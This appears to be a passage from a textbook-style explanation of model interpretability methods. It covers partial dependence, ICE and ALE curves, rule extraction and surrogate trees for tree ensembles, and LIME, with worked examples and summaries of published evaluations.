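For trees, a shortcut calculates partial dependence without the data. At a split on the plotted feature, the calculation follows the branch for v. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. In the patient tree, 10% of younger patients, 80% of older smokers and 40% of older non-smokers are ill. Younger patients make up 60% of the training cases, so the partial dependence is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 for smokers and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22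 for non-smokers. An ensemble averages or adds the results of its trees. *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for tree ensembles that also separates joint effects into individual effects and interactions.

Plotting two features at once gives a surface instead of a curve. Friedman did this with a boosted model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets. Gallium and zirconium were the most influential features, but the prediction hardly depended on either when the other was at its lowest values. The effect of each grew as the other increased. A curve for gallium alone averages its effect over all zirconium levels.

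### One curve per case

Averaging can hide an effect completely. Suppose a model returns x₁ for half of the cases and −x₁ for the other half, depending on a yes-or-no feature. If x₁ is set to 0.8 for every case, half of the outputs are 0.8, half are −0.8, and the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of x₁, so the partial dependence curve is flat, although x₁ affects every prediction.

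*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) solves this by leaving out the averaging. Its individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve per case, showing how that case's prediction would change if only the plotted feature changed. In the example, half of the curves rise with a slope of 1 and half fall with a slope of −1. The plot needs no predictions beyond those used to compute partial dependence, which is the average of these curves.

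When many curves lie at different heights, differences in slope are hard to see. A centred ICE plot shifts all curves to start from the same point. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the centred curves coincide. Colouring the curves by a second feature can show what the effect depends on, and a derivative plot shows at which feature values the slopes differ most.

Goldstein and colleagues give an example with 156 patients from a trial of depression treatments. An ensemble of trees predicted each patient's symptom score after 15 weeks from the treatment (cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine) and 37 background features. The average curve was flat, so the treatments looked equally good. But for individual patients, changing the treatment moved the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, a difference the researchers call clinically highly significant. The model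 generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

A flexible model can also learn such a pattern from noise, especially with so few patients. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest a visual test. The analyst generates 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment has no interactions, fits the same type of model to each, and hides the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who can't tell them apart has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot to be clearly identifiable for the depression data, but found only modest evidence of an interaction in a second example about wine. The test would be more convincing with viewers who had not seen the real plot before.

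### Three curves for the same feature

Partial dependence and ICE plots have the same problem with correlated features as unrestricted shuffling. Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To compute the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.9, the analyst combines 0.9 with every x₂ in the data, including 0.1, although the data contain no such case. The average of x₂ is 1/2, so the curve is the straight line x₁/2.

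An alternative is to average the model's output only over cases that have the chosen value of x₁. In these cases x₂ has the same value, so this conditional average is x₁². It uses only realistic inputs, but it mixes the effects of the two features. If the model were f = x₂, which ignores x₁, the conditional average for x₁ would still rise from 0 to 1. Friedman preferred partial dependence for this reason.

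Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems. Apley (2016) introduced them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, which later appeared in a journal with Zhu as co-author. The method divides the range of x₁ into intervals with equal numbers of cases. For each case, it computes the model's output with x₁ at the upper and the lower end of the case's own interval and leaves the other features unchanged. It then averages the differences within each interval and adds them up from left to right:

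ALE(v) = sum of the average differences in all intervals up to v − constant

The constant makes the curve average zero over the data. If the example is split into four intervals, the average x₂ in each is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, in order. Moving x₁ across an interval of width 0.25 changes the output by 0.25 × x₂, so the average differences are about 0.03, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.22. The running total reaches 0.125 at x₁ = 0.5 and 0.5 at x₁ = 1, which matches x₁²/2.

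| Curve | Result for x₁ | Question it answers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁/2 | What would the average output be if every case had this x₁ and kept its x₂? | Many unrealistic combinations |
| Conditional average | x₁² | What is the average output for cases that have this x₁? | Only real combinations |
| Accumulated local effects | x₁²/2, up to a constant | How much do small changes in x₁ add up to, each measured on cases near that value? | Real cases, moved by less than one interval |

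In the real data the output is x₁², because the two features rise together. The ALE curves of x₁ and x₂ each account for half of this, so they add up to the correct total. Conditional averages attribute all of x₁² to each feature and so count it twice.

Apley tested the curves on 200 artificial cases with two strongly correlated features and the outcome x₁ + x₂². For a tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while partial dependence was far off because the tree predicted poorly in corners without data. With neural networks trained on 50 new data sets, partial dependence was too inaccurate in many runs to be of much use. ALE also needs only two predictions per case, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence at 50 values needs 50.

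When interactions are strong, it is less clear which curve is better. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed around 0 with correlation ρ, partial dependence for f = x₁ × x₂ is flat, whereas ALE gives the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley argues that the parabola may be more revealing, because raising x₁ raises the output where x₂ is positive and lowers it where x₂ is negative. But he thinks the choice is largely unimportant in practice, since nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE plots mainly for independent features.

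### Uncertainty bands and marks for the data

All these curves are estimates. The usual way to draw an uncertainty band is to retrain the model on many resampled data sets, compute the curve each time and shade the range that contains most of the results. Keeping one model and varying only the cases used for averaging takes less computation, but the band will usually be too narrow. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) used simulations to separate the variation due to retraining from the variation due to the choice of cases. For one partial dependence curve of a well-tuned XGBoost model, retraining accounted for about 96% of the variance.

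A band also does not show errors shared by all the retrained models. In one of their simulations, two features had a correlation of 0.9. The partial dependence curve for one of them had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across retrained XGBoost models, but it typically differed from the true curve by 0.39. A 95% band of about ±0.24 would have missed the true curve over much of its range. Increasing the data from 1,250 to 10,000 cases lowered the partial dependence curve's mean squared error only from 0.17 to 0.12. The error of the ALE curve, measured against its own true curve, fell from 0.039 to 0.005. A model made of smooth curves and pair terms had a partial dependence error below 0.01 even with the smaller data set. The smooth model, whose form matched the true function, probably did better because it extrapolated correctly and the trees did not.

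Heiß and colleagues also studied whether to compute the curves on training data or on separate data. Unlike permutation importance, the curves were not noticeably worse on training data, and the larger number of cases helped. The number of cases matters most for ALE, because each interval needs enough of its own. For an overfitted XGBoost model, the variance of one ALE curve was 0.10 on the training data and 0.60 on a separate fifth of the data. For partial dependence, the variances were 0.23 and 0.24. Averaging the curves from five rounds of cross-validation was often the best choice for overfitted models. The simulations covered only two types of model and a few features, so the results may not hold for large data sets with hundreds of columns.

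Marks on the plot can show where the data lie. Friedman puts small lines along the horizontal axis that divide the cases into tenths. If the last line is halfway along the axis, the right half of the curve depends on a tenth of the cases. But each set of marks covers only one feature. In the example with x₂ = x₁, values of 0.9 and 0.1 are both common, and the marks would not show that they never occur together.

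Goldstein and colleagues instead put a dot on each ICE curve at the case's real value. In their wine example, a neural network predicted quality from acidity and other measurements. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted quality fell and then rose as the pH increased, but the rising part had no dots. The model had probably carried over the trend from stronger wines. Since the data don't limit a model's predictions for inputs far from any real case, a developer can also deliberately make these curves misleading.

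### Separate curves for separate regions

ICE plots show that an effect varies, but hundreds of lines are hard to describe. Recent work on regional effects instead uses one curve for each group of cases, as with the conditional curves for additive models.

To find the groups, an algorithm needs a measure of how much the individual curves differ. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* takes the variance of the local effects at each value of the feature, averages it over all values and takes the square root. In the example with slopes of 1 and −1, the variance at x₁ is x₁². If x₁ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, the average is 1/3 and its square root is 0.58. Splitting the cases by the yes-or-no feature reduces this to 0 and replaces the single flat curve with two correct ones. The paper uses partial dependence for this search even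 when features are correlated, on the grounds that biased curves still differ from each other when there is a real interaction. Extrapolation alone may also make the curves differ, in which case the search could produce an unnecessary split.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains an older measure for pairs of features, the H-statistic, which is the share of the variance in a two-feature partial dependence surface that the two single-feature curves do not account for. In the example, both single-feature curves are flat, so the share is 100%. An analyst can use the statistic to choose which surface to plot, but it does not provide the regions.

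Importance bars can also be drawn for individual regions. *Regional Explanations* (2026) measures how much the error within a region grows when the model cannot use a feature. It assumes that feature effects within each region are roughly additive, and the paper calls choosing the regions a key challenge. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions where different explanation methods agree, since interactions are a major reason they disagree.

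Smaller regions also contain fewer cases. If an analyst splits 1,000 cases into eight equal regions and computes ALE curves with 25 intervals, each interval has only five cases on average. Each region's curve should therefore have its own uncertainty band, preferably computed by repeating both the search for regions and the training of the model.

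## Ensembles: showing the trees and rules inside

Curves treat an ensemble as a black box, although every tree inside it is a readable set of if-then rules. But an ensemble can have too many rules to read. A forest of 500 trees with 100 leaves each has 50,000 rules, one for each leaf. Many are nearly the same. For example, one tree may predict illness for smokers over 50 and another for smokers over 52. To get a readable picture, an analyst can select a few rules, fit one tree to the ensemble's outputs, or convert the ensemble into one tree with exactly the same outputs.

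### Extracting, pruning and selecting rules

Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, demonstrates rule extraction on an artificial game. A team of 10 comes from a pool of 20 players and wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 takes part. A forest of 100 trees, trained on 100 games, yielded 1,835 different combinations of conditions. The inTrees software reduces them in four steps:

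1. Collect the conditions along each path and give each combination the most common class among all training cases that satisfy it.
2. Record each rule's frequency (the share of cases it covers), its error and its length.
3. Leave out one condition at a time, and delete it for good if the error hardly rises, for example by less than 5% of its previous value.
4. Build an ordered list. Add the rule with the lowest error, remove the cases it covers, and repeat until no rule beats a default prediction for the remaining cases.

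One extracted rule predicts a loss if players 1, 2 and 19 are all absent. It covers 7% of the games and makes no errors. Without the condition on player 19, it covers 22% and still makes no errors, so inTrees deletes that condition. The final list predicts a win if player 2 plays without player 1, a win if player 1 plays without player 2, and a loss otherwise.

The list takes its conditions from the forest's trees but does not combine the trees' votes. A forest can add up weak evidence from hundreds of rules, while the list uses only the first rule that matches. Deng also measured errors against the true outcomes, not against the forest's predictions. On 20 public data sets, the lists had significantly lower error rates than an ordinary decision tree on 13 and higher ones on 5. The lists are therefore good classifiers, but these results do not measure how faithfully they describe the forest.

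RuleFit selects rules with the lasso and keeps each selected rule at its full length. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that chooses the rules and their depth together, so it can include a few long rules for complicated interactions while keeping most rules short.

### One surrogate tree for the whole forest

A global surrogate tree learns from the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes, much as BETA fits rules to a black box. It keeps the broad pattern of the predictions but loses any detail that its few leaves can't represent. Analysts measure its fidelity on new cases.

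*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 such methods in 11 simulations and on 67 benchmark data sets, limiting most models to about ten leaves or conditions. On the 39 classification sets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, ahead of two kinds of surrogate tree. An ordinary surrogate tree did best on the 13 largest sets. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, which puts a small additive model in each leaf instead of a constant, was closest to the forest on 23 of 28 sets. These rankings don't measure how closely even the best method matched the forest.

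Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each method used the same features as the forest. In a simulation of Deng's game, RuleFit agreed best with the forest's predictions but differed considerably in the features it used. The forest's most typical tree, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, matched the forest's use of features well but predicted numerical outcomes quite differently. In one simulation, this tree had 671 splits. It also split on many features that were pure noise, as the forest had, so it is a poor guide to the data even though it represents the forest fairly.

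### Born-again trees

A forest can be converted exactly into a single tree because it has only finitely many cut-offs. Suppose the trees in a small forest split age at 40, 50 and 60 and BMI at 25 and 30. These cut-offs divide all possible patients into 4 × 3 = 12 boxes. Within a box, each tree makes the same prediction for every patient, so the forest does too. A single tree that predicts the forest's class for each of the 12 boxes therefore reproduces the forest completely.

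Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, present an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. It works on rectangular blocks of boxes. A block with only one class needs no question. For any other block, the algorithm looks for the best cut-off:

depth(block) = 1 + the smallest value, over all cut-offs, of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm stores the result for each block because different sequences of cuts can lead to the same block. The example has only 60 blocks, but ten features with nine cut-offs each produce 10 billion boxes. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches the forest everywhere.

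The tests used small forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. The table shows averages over ten rounds of cross-validation for exact trees of minimum depth.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy, forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
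| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

On average, the exact tree has eleven times as many leaves as the forest it replaces. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth lowers the average to 227 leaves, which is still more than four times as many as the forest has. The tree is this large partly because it has to match the forest's predictions even for impossible inputs, such as pregnant men.

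Pruning removes every split that has no training cases on one side. The pruned tree still gives each training case the forest's prediction, but it may give new cases a different one. The changed accuracy for breast cancer and diabetes shows that this happened. Vidal and colleagues report how accurate the pruned trees are, but not how often they agree with the forest. *RuleExplorer* counts born-again trees among the methods that lose fidelity, which is true only of the pruned version.

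A faster variant samples 1,000 boxes to choose each split and then uses a solver to prove that every leaf contains only one class. The resulting trees remain exact but have about 20% more leaves. This variant took less than a minute on a data set with 50 features and over 130,000 cases.

### Rules as rows of a matrix

ExMatrix puts the rules of a forest into the same kind of grid used for decision sets, where a coloured rectangle in each cell shows the values that satisfy the condition. A reader can scan down a column to see how all the rules use one feature, which is hard to do across hundreds of tree diagrams. But ExMatrix puts all the rules into one view, and even at one pixel per row, 50,000 rules would fill 46 screens that are 1,080 pixels high.

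*RuleExplorer* first shows 80 representative rules and keeps the others hidden but available. A bar beside each row shows how many similar rules are hidden. When the user selects some rows and zooms in, the software chooses new representatives from the hidden rules nearby.

Selecting rules only for their agreement with the ensemble would favour common rules and hide rare ones, so RuleExplorer gives each rule an anomaly score. A logistic regression predicts a rule's class from its conditions, and the score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the rule's actual class. If rules with similar conditions nearly always reject a credit application, a rule that approves it might score 0.9. The software then looks for 80 rules that reproduce the ensemble's predictions and have high anomaly scores, accepting a loss of up to 1% in fidelity to raise the scores.

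The developers tested this selection on twelve ensembles from six data sets, with 2,126 to 52,455 rules each. Four of them give an idea of the results:

| Ensemble | Rules | Fidelity, RuleExplorer | Fidelity, RuleMatrix | Average anomaly score, RuleExplorer | Average anomaly score, RuleMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, forest | 7,085 | 95.4% | 95.0% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Wine quality, boosted trees | 7,474 | 83.5% | 80.7% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
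| Obesity, boosted trees | 30,458 | 94.7% | 83.9% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Dry beans, boosted trees | 52,455 | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Across all twelve ensembles, fidelity on test data ranged from 83.5% to 97.4%. RuleExplorer beat RuleMatrix by 7 to 11 percentage points on three ensembles and by less than 3 points, or not at all, on the other nine. The higher anomaly scores are weaker evidence because only RuleExplorer's selection method is designed to increase them.

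In a case study, a bank account manager and a data scientist examined a forest for credit card approvals. The rule with the highest anomaly score approved young, single, unemployed applicants with modest incomes. It covered only one applicant, an 18-year-old recorded as having ten years of work experience, and the manager concluded that the approval was a labelling error. Of the 20 most anomalous rules, most came from accidental associations, such as one between approval and having a driver's licence. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6% after label corrections and additional training data. However, about two thirds of the 500 test cases were synthetic, and the same two people had labelled them, so part of the improvement reflects closer agreement with their judgement.

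In a second case study, a stock trader raised the accuracy of a model with 81,000 rules from 56.3% to 59.2% by removing and adding features. He checked the accuracy on the same test period after each change, so the gain on new data may be smaller.

The developers also interviewed six experts, three of whom had not taken part in the case studies. All six were satisfied and found the matrix easy to learn because it resembles a spreadsheet. The developers did not compare their tool with another, which they name as important future work. Selecting the rules took about a minute for the credit model and three to four hours for the stock model.

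### Paths, votes and stumps

For a single case, a forest of 500 trees produces 500 votes, each with its own path through a tree. If 310 trees vote "ill" and 190 vote "healthy", a display of the votes shows that the forest is divided, which the predicted class alone does not show. A display of the paths shows which conditions recur among the 310 trees. *VisRuler* (2021) describes iForest as a tool of this kind, with information about the trees and an overview of the paths behind a prediction. VisRuler itself places rules from random forests and boosted trees in one map, where users can find unusual rules from either, rules that lead to a certain class, or rules that apply to a particular case.

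*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) returns to surrogates but makes each part as simple as possible. It imitates a two-class model with decision stumps, which are trees with only one question. One motive was that users of SuRE, an earlier display of surrogate rules, almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time.

The stumps come from AdaBoost, a boosting method that gives more weight to cases the previous stumps got wrong. A stump with the weighted error rate err receives the voting weight

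α = log((1 − err)/err).

A stump with an error rate of 10% gets a weight of 2.2, one with an error rate of 40% gets 0.4, and one no better than chance gets 0. Bar charts show these votes for each feature. The user can compare surrogates with different numbers of stumps to see how fidelity grows with size, and can move a cut-off to see which cases change class.

Each stump depends on one feature, so their sum is an additive model, which cannot represent interactions such as the one in the machine monitor from the first section. However many stumps are added, the model can agree with the monitor on at most 80 of the 100 readings, because a sum of separate votes for temperature and running state gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues evaluated the tool with two worked use cases and interviews with data analysts and model developers. These methods can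 reveal usability problems but do not measure whether people understand a model better.

### Maps of similar cases

A forest also provides a measure of similarity between cases. Two cases are close if they often land in the same leaf, and their proximity is the share of trees in which this happens. Take three patients and a forest of five trees, with numbered leaves:

| Patient | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 |
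|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Patients A and B share a leaf in trees 1, 2, 4 and 5, so their proximity is 4/5 = 0.8. Patient C shares a leaf with them only in tree 2, so C's proximity to each is 0.2. Subtracting these proximities from 1 gives a distance of 0.2 between A and B, and 0.8 between C and each of them. Multidimensional scaling, a standard projection method, then places all patients on a plane so that the distances on the map match these distances as closely as possible. An ill patient in the middle of a healthy cluster may be a labelling error or an unusual case.

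Unlike a map based on the raw features, this one is largely unaffected by features that the forest does not use, and it doesn't require choosing how to weigh years of age against points of BMI. But a plane cannot show all the distances correctly. For example, four patients who never share a leaf are all at distance 1 from each other, and no four points on a plane are equally far apart.

The map can also make a forest seem more accurate than it is. If the trees grow until each leaf contains only one class, an ill patient and a healthy patient both used to train a tree never share a leaf in it. The classes then separate on the map even if the forest predicts poorly for new patients. Counting only the trees trained without either patient avoids this, but leaves about 14% of the trees, or 68 of 500.

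Such a map can show each tree as a point. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) groups similar trees using a distance based on both their predictions and their rules.

### When 95% agreement is not enough

The main objection to surrogates is that they can be wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose a forest flags 40 of 1,000 patients as ill. A surrogate that labels everyone healthy matches the forest on 96% of patients but misses all 40 who were flagged.

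One solution is to report fidelity locally. Agreement among the flagged patients alone would be 0%, which exposes the problem. Displays can also report it for each leaf or rule, as RuleMatrix does. However, small groups give uncertain figures, and local reports are most needed for rare cases, which have the least data. If the surrogate and forest agree on 19 of the 20 test cases in a leaf, a 95% confidence interval for the true agreement runs from 75% to over 99%.

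Exact methods avoid the problem. A born-again tree also avoids a harder one, which is that a surrogate may use different features from the original, such as the machine monitor's lamp instead of its motor sensor. The born-again tree cannot make this substitution because it has to match the original on every possible input, including a running machine with a broken lamp. The pruned version is not guaranteed to match the original on combinations of feature values that are missing from the training data.

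Exact trees can be large, but this is mainly a problem for someone who wants to read the whole tree. The exact tree for breast cancer has over 2,000 leaves, but its average depth is 12.5, so a single prediction involves about a dozen questions on average. TreeSHAP can explain a single case without a surrogate by computing attributions directly from the ensemble's trees.

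## LIME: a small linear model around one prediction

A surrogate for a whole forest tends to be either large or inaccurate. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a model only near one input, where a linear model with a few weights may be good enough. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents it as a method that works for any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs.

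### From a prediction to a bar chart

Suppose a classifier gives an email a 90% probability of being spam. LIME explains this prediction in five steps:

1. Describe the email by yes-or-no features, one for the presence of each word. For a photograph, the features are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The classifier itself may use quite different features.
2. Create variants of the input by removing random features. LIME draws at random how many features to keep, and then which ones. Removed words disappear from the text, and removed superpixels turn grey.
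3. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability of spam.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the recorded probabilities.

Write x for the original input, z for a variant and z′ for the variant's list of ones (feature present) and zeros (feature absent). The weight in step 4 comes from the proximity kernel

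π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. With f for the classifier's output and g for the linear model, step 5 minimises the weighted squared loss, summed over all variants:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

LIME selects K features with the lasso and then computes their weights by least squares, because finding the best K features exactly would take too long. In 2016, using 5,000 variants of the input, explaining one prediction of a forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image prediction by Google's Inception network took about 10 minutes.

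For text, the result is a bar chart of the K words, often next to the document with the same words highlighted. The colour shows which class a word supports. For images, the usual picture shows the superpixels with the largest positive weights and greys out the rest. In one example by Ribeiro and colleagues, Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The visible patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

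### Two documents with two words

Two invented documents each contain only the words A and B. There are four possible variants, and for now they all have the same weight.

| Words present | Classifier, document 1 | Linear model, document 1 | Classifier, document 2 | Linear model, document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
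| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

For document 1, the linear model is 0.1 + 0.7 × A + 0.1 × B. It matches the classifier exactly, so the weights of 0.7 and 0.1 are a complete explanation.

In document 2, the words raise the output only when they occur together. The best linear model is −0.1 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B, which is wrong by 0.2 for every variant and predicts a negative probability when both words are absent. Its bar chart shows two bars of 0.4, as if each word contributed on its own.

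The bars for document 2 also depend on the kernel width. If each missing word multiplies a variant's weight by q, the linear model gives each word a weight of 0.8/(1 + q). This is 0.4 if all variants count equally (q = 1), 0.53 if q is 0.5, and nearly 0.8 with a very narrow kernel. The last value correctly describes the effect of removing one word from the full document, but no kernel width makes the chart show that each word matters only when the other is present.

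Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unfaithful when the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing the result to the user. The yes-or-no features also cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no superpixel is responsible.

### Picking a few explanations for the whole model

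Nobody has time to read thousands of local explanations, so submodular pick chooses a small number of inputs whose explanations together cover the model's important features. It explains every input in a collection and gives each feature j the importance

Iⱼ = √(sum of the absolute weights of feature j over all explanations).

It then adds inputs one at a time, always choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered.

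Suppose the explanation for email 1 contains "price" and "offer", the one for email 2 contains "price", "offer" and "free", and the one for email 3 contains only "meeting", all with weights of 1. "Price" and "offer" each have an importance of √2, about 1.41, and the other words each have an importance of 1. The method picks email 2 first, with a total of 3.83. Email 1 would then add no new words, so the method picks email 3 next. The selected inputs always cover at least 63% of the total importance that the best set of the same size would cover. The method does not transfer directly to images, because a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

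### Tests with known features and simulated users

To check whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs. These models used at most 10 words for any review. LIME's 10-word explanations recovered over 90% of these words on average, for both types of model and both data sets. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes, did much worse on trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The test measures only whether the right words appear, so an explanation that listed both words in document 2 would count as a success even if their weights were wrong.

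Another test simulated the choice between two random forests. Ten artificial features were related to the outcome in the training and validation data but not in the test data. The two forests in each pair had almost the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Simulated users distrusted any artificial feature they saw in an explanation, and they picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Submodular pick helped most when users saw only a few explanations.

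### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known text example is a support vector machine that sorts posts from two internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME showed that some of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of these belonged to the atheism group.

Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand and then trained a second classifier. To test both classifiers outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects.

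| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the newsgroup test data would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations for six documents, with six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or the greedy method, and the documents were chosen by submodular or random pick, with 100 workers for each combination. The workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four groups. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents. However, they judged only one pair of classifiers, and one of the two relied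 on obviously irrelevant words, which are easier to spot than misleading words that sound religious.

In a further experiment, crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations, and their markings produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and another five on each of the resulting 50, which made 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers never saw, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the documents than when they were chosen at random. With submodular pick, workers removed about 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these.

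### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and answered questions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the questions again.

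| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again, and being asked the same question twice may have made them suspicious. These effects probably don't explain the whole jump from 12 to 25. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. The study did not include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good model too, which would make them of little use.

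### Different charts for the same prediction

Because LIME draws its variants at random, a second run on the same prediction can produce a different chart. *Green LIME* (2025) lists this instability as the most frequent criticism in the literature, though Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to the noise. *S-LIME* (2021) demonstrated the instability on a forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. LIME explained the same prediction 100 times, using five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. The lasso adds to the instability because it can select spurious features.

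LIME has an additional source of randomness when it explains predictions on tables. By default, it divides each numerical feature into quarters of the data and uses the yes-or-no feature "in the same quarter as the original". But the model being explained needs actual numbers, so LIME draws a random value within the chosen quarter. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a fixed random seed or a deterministic sampling method for consistent results. A fixed seed produces the same chart every time, but it hides how much the chart would change with another seed. Repeating the explanation with different seeds and drawing the spread of each bar is more informative.

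More variants reduce the noise, but *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying a deep network many times can be too slow. *GLIME* (2023) derives how many variants are enough to guarantee that the weights are close to their final values. The formula contains the factor 2⁴ᵈ for d features, so each additional feature multiplies the number of variants by at least 16. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer variants may be enough in practice.

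### What the weights converge to

Even with unlimited variants, the final weights may not describe the model well. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated these weights for linear models, using a version of LIME for tables. Each weight equals the model's true weight for the feature multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel width and the input. Features that the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, as they should.

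However, the factor can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output rises steadily with age and the patient is 45, in the quarter from 40 to 50. LIME compares variants inside this quarter with variants outside it. Outside, younger variants have lower outputs and older ones have higher outputs. If these differences cancel out, the average output outside equals the average inside, and age disappears from the chart. In one test, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although both matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ was zero.

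This problem comes from dividing features into intervals. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), LIME recovers the weights of a linear model exactly in the limit if it skips this step. For text, where no intervals are needed, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees when LIME uses many variants of the text. But for models that divide the input space into boxes, as trees do, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that LIME's default version for tables produces artefacts that can mislead readers.

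### Unrealistic variants and missed predictions

LIME's variants are often unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with grey holes or emails with random words missing. For tables, the usual sampling ignores relations between features, as unrestricted shuffling does. The classifier's outputs for such inputs still help determine the linear model's weights.

*Regional Explanations* adds an objection that applies even when the features are independent. Suppose a model uses features 1 and 2 when a switch is off, and features 3 and 4 when it is on. For an input with the switch off, features 3 and 4 don't affect the prediction. But some variants have the switch on, so their outputs depend on features 3 and 4, and LIME can give these features weight. A narrower kernel reduces the influence of such variants but also leaves fewer useful variants for the fit.

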